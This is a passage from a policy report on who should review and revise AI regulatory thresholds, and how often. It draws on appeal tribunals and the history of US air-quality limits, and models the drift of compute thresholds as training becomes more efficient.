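But a court hears only the cases that people bring. A developer that thinks a threshold is too strict has a clear financial loss and can afford lawyers. Somebody who thinks the threshold is too lax faces a small share of a risk that falls on everyone, and courts in the EU and the US often refuse to hear such people. If judges set thresholds, they would therefore mostly hear arguments for loosening them. Governments can partly correct this by suing, though they won't do so every time a threshold is too lax. Germany, for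 example, brought the BENPAT case because the Board of Appeal had cut back the testing that ECHA had ordered.

Unlike an expert committee, a court would also have to wait for a new lawsuit before it could revise a threshold to reflect new science. Precedent would make this worse. It helps judges interpret a law consistently, but a 2027 ruling that 50% was the right score on some test would be a poor guide in 2029, when both the test and the models had changed.

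Judges' limited technical knowledge is a serious objection to letting them set thresholds, but a much weaker one to letting them review decisions. In the coal tar case, the judges found a basic mistake that the Commission's specialists had missed, though they couldn't have written a better classification and didn't try to. Courts seem well suited to striking down unlawful thresholds and designations made without reasons, but badly suited to choosing the thresholds themselves.

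### A specialist tribunal with short deadlines

Someone who wants appellate bodies to do more can reply that these are faults of ordinary courts. A tribunal could have technical members, face a legal deadline, and accept complaints from people who think a threshold is too weak.

Britain already has a similar appeal system for energy, which shows that a tribunal can correct one part of a complicated number within a fixed time. The regulator Ofgem limits how much gas and electricity networks can charge, and the companies can appeal to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Its panels, which include economists and business specialists, have six months to decide and can take one more if they need it. If a panel finds that Ofgem was wrong, it can substitute its own figure. When several networks appealed in 2021, the CMA kept Ofgem's main estimate of the return investors needed but removed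 a separate deduction from it.

| Body | Question it asks | Can it substitute its own decision? | Effect of the decision during an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Court, on a designation | Was it lawful? | No | In force unless the court suspends it |
| US federal courts, on an agency's decision | Was it lawful and reasoned? | Usually not | In force unless the court suspends it |
| ECHA's Board of Appeal | Did ECHA make a legal or scientific error? | Yes | Suspended automatically |
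| CMA, on energy network charges | Was it wrong? | Yes | In force unless the CMA suspends it |

Specialist tribunals can also be slow. The European Patent Office's boards of appeal include engineers and scientists, yet 729 of their technical cases were more than two years old at the end of 2024. The office's *Annual Report 2025 of the Boards of Appeal* (2026) shows that they cut this to 234 within a year, which was still about a tenth of all pending cases. Without a deadline, an AI tribunal could easily build up a similar backlog.

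Even the CMA's six months would be slow for AI. A tribunal that dealt only with individual models might decide appeals in 60 days, because it would examine one set of test results rather than a whole industry's costs. It could replace a wrong designation with its own decision. If it thought the threshold itself was faulty, it could send it back to the regulator with reasons and a deadline for replying. The regulator would remain responsible for the threshold and could revise it later without waiting for another appeal.

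Sixty days would sometimes be too short to repeat a test, especially a laboratory trial in biology. The tribunal would then have to decide on the evidence it had, and the law would need to specify which side should get the benefit of the doubt. In disputes over a duty to test, that should probably be the regulator.

Members would be hard to find because they would need the same scarce knowledge as an expert panel, but no ties to the developer or to the regulator whose decision they were reviewing. There might also be too few cases for full-time members to stay in practice. ECHA's Board received 170 appeals in its first 12 years, about 14 a year, from an industry with many more companies than frontier AI has. Part-time members chosen for each case, such as a cyber specialist or a virologist, could solve this, but many of them would have other jobs that created conflicts of interest.

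A tribunal could also hear secret evidence if its members had security clearance. It could then review the NSA's label for covered frontier models, which a developer currently has no right to appeal. The NSA could show its test tasks to the members but not to the developer. But the developer would then have to argue against evidence it couldn't see, so it would need a cleared specialist to question the NSA on its behalf.

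## Air-quality limits: a regulator, a science panel and a court acting on one number

US limits on air pollution have gone through a regulator, an expert panel and a court many times since Congress created the present system in 1977. No AI threshold has yet gone through all three, so the air pollution record is useful for seeing how these bodies behave when they share responsibility for one number.

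### The five-year cycle

The Clean Air Act requires the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common pollutants in outdoor air. The limits cover six pollutants, including ozone and fine particles. The main limit for each must be "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". A secondary limit protects things like crops, forests and buildings.

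A review of these limits goes roughly as follows, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s 2015 Ozone Air Quality Standards* (2017):

1. EPA scientists summarise the research published since the last review. For ozone in 2013, that meant more than 1,000 studies.
2. Staff estimate the harm at different levels of pollution and give the administrator a range of possible limits.
3. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, seven outside experts whom the administrator appoints, checks this work and recommends a limit. Specialists on the pollutant usually join them, and the panel for the 2015 ozone limit had 20 members.
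4. The administrator proposes a limit, takes public comments and makes the final decision.
5. Companies, states and health groups can challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The administrator can reject the committee's advice but must explain any important departure from it, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The law requires a review every five years and lets the administrator revise a limit sooner.

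A new limit takes a long time to clean the air. EPA first decides which areas exceed it, and states then have up to three years to write plans for cutting emissions there. Areas with the worst ozone get 20 years to comply.

### Fine particles: from 15 to 12 to 9

Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs, and research links them to heart attacks and asthma. EPA set the first annual limit in 1997, at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. In 2006 the committee recommended 13 to 14, but the administrator kept 15.

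The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2009 that EPA had not adequately explained why 15 was strict enough. It sent the limit back to the agency but left it in force. EPA cut the limit to 12 in December 2012, nearly four years later, partly because of a court order and a consent agreement (Esworthy, *Air Quality*, 2015).

The next review ended in December 2020 with the committee divided. Some members thought the evidence linking fine particles to deaths was too uncertain to justify a change. Others pointed to studies that found harm where the air was already cleaner than the limit required. The administrator kept the limit at 12. Each study reported the average pollution in the places it covered, and the mean of those averages was 13.5, so he reasoned that the limit was already cautious given the evidence.

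A new administrator reopened the question after Joe Biden became president. The whole committee now agreed that 12 was too high. Most members wanted 8 to 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. In 2024 the administrator chose 9, just below the lowest average in the key US studies, which was 9.3.

New research explains part of the change, because the study with the 9.3 average came out after the earlier review. But the two administrators also read the evidence differently, one comparing the limit with the middle of the studies' averages and the other with the lowest. No experiment could show which comparison was right, because the choice depends on how much protection people should get from a harm that is likely but not certain at low levels.

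Industry groups argued that EPA's own analysis supported a limit of 10. The agency had found that a limit 15–18% above a study's average, or about 10.7 to 11, would generally keep exposure below the levels with the strongest evidence of harm. But the administrator wanted to protect even people living in the most polluted places. The court accepted this as a reasonable judgement, though it acknowledged that the evidence could have supported other limits.

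### A regulator that stopped defending its own limit

The D.C. Circuit heard the challenges from the industry groups and a group of states in December 2024. After Donald Trump returned to office the next month, EPA said it would write a replacement rule, which would have required publishing a proposal, taking comments and giving new reasons. In November 2025 it instead asked the court to strike down the limit. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes the request as a way to avoid the rulemaking process. The judges unanimously refused it on 26 June 2026.

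The main legal question was how much science EPA must review before an early revision. The Act requires a "thorough review" every five years. The next sentence lets the agency act "earlier or more frequently" but doesn't repeat "thorough". Before the 2024 change, EPA had updated its scientific assessment with only selected new studies. The court held that this was enough, because a full review before every early revision would stop the agency from responding promptly to new science.

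The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to take the case, replies that EPA had never revised a limit without a thorough review. It calls the review a safeguard against changes that could cost industry enormous sums. The worry is reasonable, since an administration in a hurry could pick the studies that suit it. The D.C. Circuit answered that critics can point out missing studies during the comment period, and that EPA must still give reasons that fit the evidence.

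The ruling also helps administrators who want weaker limits. The law firm Bracewell (2026) says it may give the current EPA more freedom to revisit existing limits without a full review.

The limit of 9 remains in force, but EPA has been slow to apply it. The agency had until 7 February 2026 to decide which areas exceed the limit. States and local governments objected in *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it had not ruled on any by late April. A federal court in California has since ordered it to finish by 6 February 2027. Jones (2026) reports in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* that EPA began the process in October while stating that it did not think the limit should take effect. Two petitions to the Supreme Court were pending in mid-November.

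### Ozone: a limit the panel rejected

Ground-level ozone is the main ingredient of smog and can aggravate asthma and other lung diseases. The 1997 limit was 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours. Because EPA rounded readings to two decimal places, an area could reach 0.084 and still pass.

In the next review, a panel of 23 experts unanimously recommended a limit between 0.060 and 0.070. The administrator, Stephen Johnson, chose 0.075 in March 2008. A few weeks later the panel's chair wrote to him that the members did not endorse the new limit and that it lacked the margin of safety the law required.

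EPA agreed in 2009, under President Barack Obama, to reconsider. It drafted a limit of 0.070, but Obama had the draft withdrawn in September 2011 so that EPA could wait for the next regular review. EPA missed the March 2013 deadline for that review. The Sierra Club and three other groups sued in June, and a court ordered EPA to finish by 1 October 2015. EPA adopted the 0.070 limit that day.

In July 2013, the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2008 limit of 0.075, even though the whole panel had rejected it. The judges reasoned that the panel had not made clear whether its ceiling of 0.070 was a scientific finding or an opinion about how much safety was enough. EPA would have needed a much better explanation for departing from a scientific finding. The court sent the secondary limit back to EPA because the agency had not determined how much protection plants needed.

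EPA therefore took more than seven years to reach the top of the range the panel had recommended. By 2015 the panel was advising a limit below 0.070, because it thought 0.070 would leave little margin of safety. EPA estimated that moving from 0.075 to 0.070 would prevent 320 to 660 early deaths a year outside California by 2025. That gives a rough idea of the harm done by the delay, although the full benefit would not have come immediately.

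### Costs, and how much Congress can leave open

Industry groups had also challenged the 1997 limits on ozone and particles, arguing that EPA should have considered the cost of compliance. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the Clean Air Act bases the limits on public health and doesn't mention cost at that stage.

EPA can't use its estimates of costs and benefits to choose a limit, but it still publishes them. For the 2015 ozone limit, it estimated yearly costs of $1.4 billion outside California and benefits of $2.9 billion to $5.9 billion. States can consider costs when they decide how to meet the limit.

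The industry groups also argued that Congress had given away too much of its power. Ozone and fine particles have no known safe level, so science alone can't turn "requisite to protect the public health" into a number. A lower court had agreed that EPA's reading of the law left it free to choose almost any limit. The Supreme Court held that the phrase was specific enough. It took "requisite" to mean sufficient but no stricter than necessary, and said Congress did not have to specify exactly how much harm was too much. William Rehnquist, who had objected to a similar gap in the benzene case, joined this part of the opinion.

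An American AI law that required a regulator to guard against catastrophic risk, without giving a probability, would therefore probably survive the same challenge. But the regulator would have to make the value judgement, and its answer could change with each administration, as the limit on fine particles did. Congress would also need to specify whether the regulator must consider costs. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the words "appropriate and necessary", in another part of the Clean Air Act, did require EPA to consider them.

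### Deadlines and court rulings

EPA finished eight regular reviews of ozone and fine particles between 1993 and 2020. Only one, the ozone review of 1997, ended within five years of the previous decision. The average gap was about eight years and the longest was 14.

The table covers every decision on the annual fine-particle limit since 2006 and both changes to the ozone limit in that period.

| Decision | Time since the last one | Panel's advice | EPA's choice | D.C. Circuit's ruling on the main limit |
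|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, 2006 | 9 years | 13–14 | 15 | Sent back, 2009 |
| Ozone, 2008 | Nearly 11 years | 0.060–0.070 | 0.075 | Upheld, 2013 |
| Fine particles, 2012 | 6 years | 11–13 | 12 | Upheld, 2014 |
| Ozone, 2015 | 7½ years | 0.060–0.070, preferably below 0.070 | 0.070 | Upheld, 2019 |
| Fine particles, 2020 | 8 years | Divided | 12 | None; the court put the case on hold in 2021 |
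| Fine particles, 2024 | 3 years (early revision) | 8–10 (majority), 10–11 (minority) | 9 | Upheld, 2026 |

The deadline has been useful even though EPA keeps missing it, because a missed deadline gives outsiders grounds to sue. Without the Sierra Club's lawsuit, the 2015 ozone review might have continued for years. Some members of Congress have proposed reviews every ten years, which would be closer to EPA's actual pace. Health and environmental groups object that they would then have to wait five more years before they could ask a court to set a timetable.

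The court sent back one of the five main limits it ruled on, and the secondary ozone limit twice, but it never chose a number itself. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) suggests that a limit survives in court if and only if it is consistent with the committee's advice. Four of the five rulings on main limits fit that rule, and the exception is the 2008 ozone limit. Five cases are weak evidence, and the committee and the judges may simply have found the same arguments convincing. Still, an administrator who expects to be sued has good reason to want the committee's support.

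### When administrations replaced the panel

One way to get that support is to change the committee. In 2018, EPA announced measures to speed up its reviews and disbanded a specialist panel that had helped with them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*. The ozone review then finished in a little over five years. The fine-particle review ended in the same month, but the committee was divided.

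Biden's administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed the whole committee in 2021. The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* reported that two of the dismissed members returned to the new one. The new committee agreed unanimously that 12 was too high. One of the two returning members had previously supported 12 and changed position after seeing the new evidence. That is only one person, but it suggests that new evidence, and not only new membership, led to the committee's view.

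The Trump administration dismissed the Biden-era members within days of taking office in January 2025, and the seats stayed empty for more than a year. None of the seven members appointed in March 2026 is an academic researcher, although academics usually make up most of the committee, according to *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026). The chair, Tony Cox, also led the disputed review of fine particles during Trump's first term. Two members work for industrial companies, the steelmaker Nucor and Orion Engineered Carbons. The law reserves one seat for a physician. Joselow (2026) reported in the New York Times that this seat went to an ophthalmologist, whereas earlier holders had studied how air pollution affects health.

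EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members* (2026) promises "rigorous, independent" advice and notes that two of the new members come from state pollution agencies. Former committee members are less confident, and in July they asked EPA to bring in specialist panels for every review and to choose members without financial conflicts, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members’ Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026).

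Foley Hoag suggests that repeated replacements could lead judges to give the committee's advice less weight. That would be a loss, because the duty to explain a departure from expert advice does little to constrain an administrator who can first replace the experts. The EU's scientific panel on AI has a similar weakness, because its members depend on the Commission for reappointment. Staggered terms would help, as would a rule allowing officials to remove a member only for misconduct or a conflict of interest.

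### What carries over to AI

An AI law could copy the enforceable deadline fairly easily. If the EU or California required officials to decide on its compute threshold by a set date, and let outsiders sue if they missed it, officials would find it much harder to keep postponing a review, though they could still decide to keep the old number.

The power to make quick, narrow revisions would be even more useful for AI than for air. For example, a regulator should be able to change the cut-off on a hacking test without reopening its thresholds for biology. The 2013 ozone ruling also shows why expert panels should state which parts of their advice are scientific findings and which are opinions about how much safety is enough. A regulator that rejected one of the findings would then have to give scientific reasons.

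The timetable for air-quality limits would not suit AI thresholds. EPA's new committee took office in March 2026 and held a public meeting in July. Between those dates, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, released Fable 5, took it offline and brought it back. Eight years between decisions is slow for air pollution, but the delay does less harm there because states take years to meet a new limit anyway, whereas a new AI threshold could affect the next release.

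EPA's scientific method also depends on conditions that AI regulators don't have. A given concentration of ozone affects the lungs in much the same way in 2026 as it did in 1997, so researchers can combine studies from different decades. Air pollution also harms enough people every year for researchers to estimate its effect by comparing places. A test result from an old AI model may reveal little about a new one, and there is hardly any record of harm from biological attacks to compare test results with.

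Pollution is also easier to measure than AI capability, though disputes still arise. Jones reports concerns that a common type of monitor gives readings that are too high, which could decide whether a county near the limit passes. Engineers can check a suspect monitor against a reference instrument, but there is no equivalent for checking what an AI model can do. And once most new models get nearly full marks on a test, it is no longer useful for comparing them.

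## How fast a threshold goes out of date and what that implies for the interval

An air-quality limit goes out of date mainly because scientists learn more about the damage that pollution does. An AI threshold can go out of date even if nobody learns more about the danger, because developers keep changing what a given amount of compute can do. Drift is the growing gap between what a fixed threshold covers and what it was meant to cover, and the faster that gap grows, the more often the threshold needs to be revised.

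### More models cross the line

Developers have increased the training compute of leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (November 2026). At that rate, a threshold set at the training compute of today's largest model would be only a tenth of the largest model's compute in about 17 months.

The states' threshold of 10^26 operations is already three years old. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) traces the number to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, issued when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first model known to reach it in February 2025, seven months before California adopted the same number.

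Two forecasts from spring 2025 tried to work out how many models would follow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total compute available for AI and assumed that developers would spend 30–40% of it on training models for release. They then divided that share between large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts, with 90% ranges, were:

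| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run from trends in spending, chips and training time, then used that to forecast how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP. It expected about 10 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its forecast for 2027 ranged from 10 models in the cautious scenario to 80 in the aggressive one.

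Early counts of models above 10^25 FLOP were roughly in line with Kumar and Manning's forecast. Epoch AI had found 24 at the end of 2024, and its public list reached 33 by June 2025. Another six months at that pace would have given about 42, close to the forecast of 45. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so it can't show whether the forecast for 2026 is also accurate. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that observers expected tens of models to cross the EU's threshold within months, which is at least consistent with the forecast.

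The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP are harder to check. Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above that threshold, and Epoch AI calls the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Several others, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If fivefold growth continued, the largest run would now be about ten times bigger. Developers have been publishing fewer details of their training, so they have probably completed larger runs without announcing their size.

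When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's compute from its test scores. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be.

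The European Commission should be able to produce a better count, because developers have to notify it when they cross the threshold. A yearly total would show how quickly the threshold was going out of date while revealing little about any one company.

### The same ability takes less compute

Larger training runs push more models over a fixed threshold, while better training methods let developers reach the same ability without crossing it. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute needed halves every 16 months, the ability will take about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in two years (10^26 ÷ 2^1.5). If the compute needed falls threefold every year, it will take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP (10^26 ÷ 9). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses the threefold rate in hardware: a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022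 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* gives the 16-month figure without a source. That figure is probably too slow for language models. A 16-month halving time is equivalent to only about 1.7-fold progress a year, while Epoch AI put existing estimates between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold in May 2025. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, or roughly threefold to fourfold a year.

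More recent estimates are higher and much less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), one researcher's estimates range from 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how he combined the data.

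| How fast the compute needed falls | 10^26 FLOP becomes, after two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 16 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4 years 5 months |
| Twofold a year (low end of Ho's range) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 years 4 months |
| Threefold a year | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 years 1 month |
| Tenfold a year (Ho's best guess) | 10^24 | 1 year |
| Fiftyfold a year (high end of Ho's range) | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

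If Ho's best guess is right, a model at the EU's threshold could in a year have an ability that today requires a model above the states' threshold.

The estimates vary so much because researchers have little data. One method is to find later models that match an older one with less compute and measure how fast the compute requirement fell, but few developers publish their compute, so the estimate can depend on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless version of this method could turn a fivefold gain in one month into a rate of 5^12 a year.

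Other researchers fit statistical models to all the data at once, but these models depend on doubtful assumptions. Ho, for example, once assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than Ho's result. Ho also thinks progress looks somewhat faster than it is because companies tune their models to do well on benchmarks. However, the published estimates don't fully capture improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

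Researchers also disagree about how much of the gain comes from better algorithms and how much from better data. A regulator can mostly ignore that dispute, because either one lets a developer reach a dangerous ability below the threshold. It matters more whether the developer is first to reach the ability or is catching up. The highest estimates measure catching up and may not apply to the leader, because a follower can learn from the leader's published methods or train on its outputs. A compute threshold could therefore keep covering the first model with a dangerous ability but miss later models that copy it.

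### Abilities that training compute doesn't capture

Distillation is the clearest case of copying. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, which takes far less compute than training it from scratch. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with about 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a model at 10^26 FLOP, the copy would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. The ratio may well not hold, because DistilBERT was tiny by current standards. New York's original law covered distilled models, but lawmakers removed that part in March 2026, as the Center for Data Innovation notes.

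A developer can also use more compute when the model answers questions, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the EU's threshold does not count this compute. The paper suggests, using illustrative rather than measured figures, that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might require only 10^24 in one that gets enough computing time per answer. The state laws' totals also leave out the compute that customers use later.

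This way around the threshold keeps getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on that level.

GPT-5 may have used less training compute than the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP, even though OpenAI treated its reasoning version as High risk in biology. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis which found that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI had estimated GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put GPT-5 below the threshold, but that estimate is imprecise. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so one model below the threshold doesn't mean that the largest developers have stopped crossing it.

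### Tests go out of date too

A capability threshold avoids these problems because it is based on what a model can do, however the developer achieved it. But the tests also go out of date. Ho notes that new models reach nearly full marks on benchmarks too quickly for researchers to use those benchmarks to track long-run trends.

Questions can also leak into training data. On the invented test from earlier, with 100 tasks and a cut-off of 50%, a model that can really do 40% of the tasks should score about 40. If it has seen the answers to 20 of them, it will get those 20 right along with about 32 of the other 80, for a score of 52. The regulator would then restrict a model well below the level that worried the experts.

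Better tools cause the opposite error. A model that scored 45% at launch might score 55% a year later without retraining, because the software around it has improved. Its original score would still be on file as a pass. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to attach conditions to each finding so that it lapses when those conditions no longer hold. A regulator could treat test results the same way.

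### Too many models and too few

A fixed threshold can therefore cover models that don't need attention and miss others that do. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes the original GPT-4 from 2023, which is now far behind the frontier, and the video generators Sora and Veo, which are unlikely to help anyone hack a power grid. Kumar and Manning say it is unclear whether the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to video generators, but a rule based on compute alone would cover them. A distilled model with much more dangerous abilities could be below the threshold.

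The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, calls the first kind of error a "compliance tax" on developers of harmless models. This error also makes regulators less effective, because they must spread their staff across more companies. The second kind is harder to notice, since nobody files a report on a model that the law doesn't cover.

A regulator that wants to cover only the most advanced models could tie the threshold to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would take in about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a steady workload. But the rule would exempt a dangerous model once developers trained one more than ten times larger. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends partly on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from how it compares with the frontier.

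A regulator worried about one particular ability would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that can't go on for long. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 takes about 10^23 now. In May 2025, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, and there must be many more today. Most of them are presumably harmless, so a threshold that low would do little to single out the dangerous ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and regulating by compute is no longer feasible.

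Revising the number can therefore keep a compute threshold useful for some years, but probably not forever. Bommasani and colleagues were right to advise California to plan for replacing the metric as well.

### A simple rule for the interval

Revising too rarely lets drift build up, and revising too often wastes effort. The following model illustrates how to balance the two. All its numbers are invented.

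Let K be the cost of one revision. It includes the regulator's work, the companies' cost of adapting, and any lawsuits. Let the cost of drift start at zero after each revision and grow steadily, so that after t years it is running at a × t per year. If T is the number of years between revisions, drift costs aT²/2 over the whole interval, or aT/2 a year on average. Spreading K over the same interval adds K/T a year:

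Average yearly cost = K/T + aT/2

A longer interval lowers K/T and raises aT/2. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which gives T = √(2K/a). With K = 8 and a = 4, the best interval is two years.

| Interval | Revision cost per year | Drift cost per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 years | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 years | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 8 years | 1 | 16 | 17 |

If drift ran four times faster, with a = 16, the best interval would halve to one year because of the square root in the formula. For the same reason, a regulator that wanted to revise twice as often without wasting money would need to cut the cost of each revision to a quarter.

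The table also shows that doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25%. The eight-year interval, about the average for the US air-quality reviews, more than doubles the total.

This makes the disagreement over efficiency matter less. Suppose that two years is right when the compute needed falls threefold a year, and that the harm from drift grows in proportion to the number of factors of ten by which the threshold is off. The best interval would then be about 30 months at Ho's low rate of twofold, 17 months at his best guess of tenfold and 13 months at his high rate of fiftyfold. The longest interval is only 2.4 times the shortest, even though his high rate is 25 times his low one.

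The two-year starting point is invented, so these figures don't prove that regulators should revise compute thresholds every 13 to 30 months. But a five-year cycle looks too slow on any of the estimates. The compute needed for a given ability would fall 32-fold between revisions at a rate of twofold a year, and 100,000-fold at tenfold a year.

Different parts of a rule can also have different revision intervals. Brundage and colleagues recommend occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and continuous automated checks on things that change quickly. Similarly, the level of risk the public will tolerate may stay the same for a decade, while a compute figure might need review every year or two and a cut-off on a hacking test every few months. Reopening all three together would take a lot of work, mostly on decisions that were still sound.

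### The cost of delay

The model so far assumes that a new threshold is accurate on the day it takes effect. In practice, officials gather evidence, consult and vote, and the technology moves on while they do. If a threshold takes effect L years after officials gathered the evidence for it, it has already drifted for L years at the start. Every point in the cycle is then worse by a × L:

Average yearly cost = K/T + aT/2 + aL

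The last term doesn't contain T, so delay raises the total without changing the best interval. With a = 4 and a delay of one year, the total at the two-year interval rises from 8 to 12. Cutting the delay to three months would lower it to 9. Revising every year, with the delay still at one year, would raise it to 14.

A faster procedure therefore helps separately from a shorter interval, and it helps more when drift is fast. At a = 16, a one-year delay adds as much to the total loss as the revisions and the rest of the drift combined. The EU's procedure for changing its threshold is shorter than California's, but this brings no benefit until the Commission uses it.

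If officials saved nine months by skipping consultation, they might choose a worse threshold, which could cancel out the benefit of acting sooner.

### Where the rule fails

Drift is steady in the model, but AI sometimes advances in jumps. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A threshold revised in August 2024 would have been out of date almost immediately.

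Efficiency may be just as uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the effect of individual innovations and found that one, the switch to the transformer design behind modern language models, accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. The researchers extrapolated from small experiments to much larger models, so the exact share is doubtful. But if a few big ideas produce most of the progress, the average rate is a poor guide to next year's. With revisions every two years, a regulator would wait an average of one year after a jump for the next scheduled review, plus the delay L. No fixed interval solves this, so officials also need a way to act between reviews.

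The rate might also keep rising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research and speed up efficiency gains. Ho is less sure, because some innovations only help in very large training runs, and automated researchers would still have to wait for chips. If the rate does keep rising, an interval that suits 2027 will be too long by 2029, so the regulator should review the interval along with the threshold.

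Irreversible harm is a more serious problem for the model, which assumes that the harm from drift stops when somebody corrects the threshold. That is roughly true of unnecessary paperwork, but not of a death or the release of a dangerous AI model's weights. If a threshold missed a dangerous open-weight model, lowering it a year later would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap across all capabilities at four months.

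The two errors therefore deserve different weights, but in the formula an interval that is twice the right length is as bad as one that is half the right length. Where a missed model could do permanent damage, too long an interval is the worse mistake, so a regulator unsure of the rate of drift should choose a shorter interval than the formula gives. Where the danger is modest and crossing the threshold only means some extra testing, developers can fairly ask for a longer one.

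## Ways to schedule revision without making the rules unpredictable

The interval formula assigns every revision the same cost, but a change costs developers less when they expect it. Procedures that make changes easier to foresee therefore make it worth revising more often.

### What stability is for

A developer has to commit money to chips, staff and safeguards months before it has a model to test. If the threshold might move before the release, the developer can't budget for the duties it will face. Frequent changes can also lead to unequal treatment, for example if two companies release equally capable models a month apart and only the second has to add safeguards.

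*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules, whose content is set before people act, with standards, whose content a court or official decides afterwards. A limit of 10^26 operations is a rule, and a duty to take reasonable care is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, but they are easier for people to apply when deciding what to do. A threshold that changes every few months loses some of this advantage, because the regulator has to keep rewriting it and developers have to guess the next number, much as they would guess how a court might read a standard.

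*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes regulators' respectable reasons for disliking revision. Making somebody comply with a rule that officials could soon soften may seem unfair, and an agency that keeps changing its mind can look weak. The researchers also suspect that companies prefer a badly designed rule to one that keeps disrupting their plans, and that public-interest groups fear repeated fights over the same rule would favor companies.

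Officials can also loosen a rule just as it starts to bind. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and model weights. That May, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced in a press release that it would not enforce it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the press release was a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the original rule was still legally in effect. Companies that had prepared early had spent money unnecessarily, which gives companies a reason to delay preparing for future rules.

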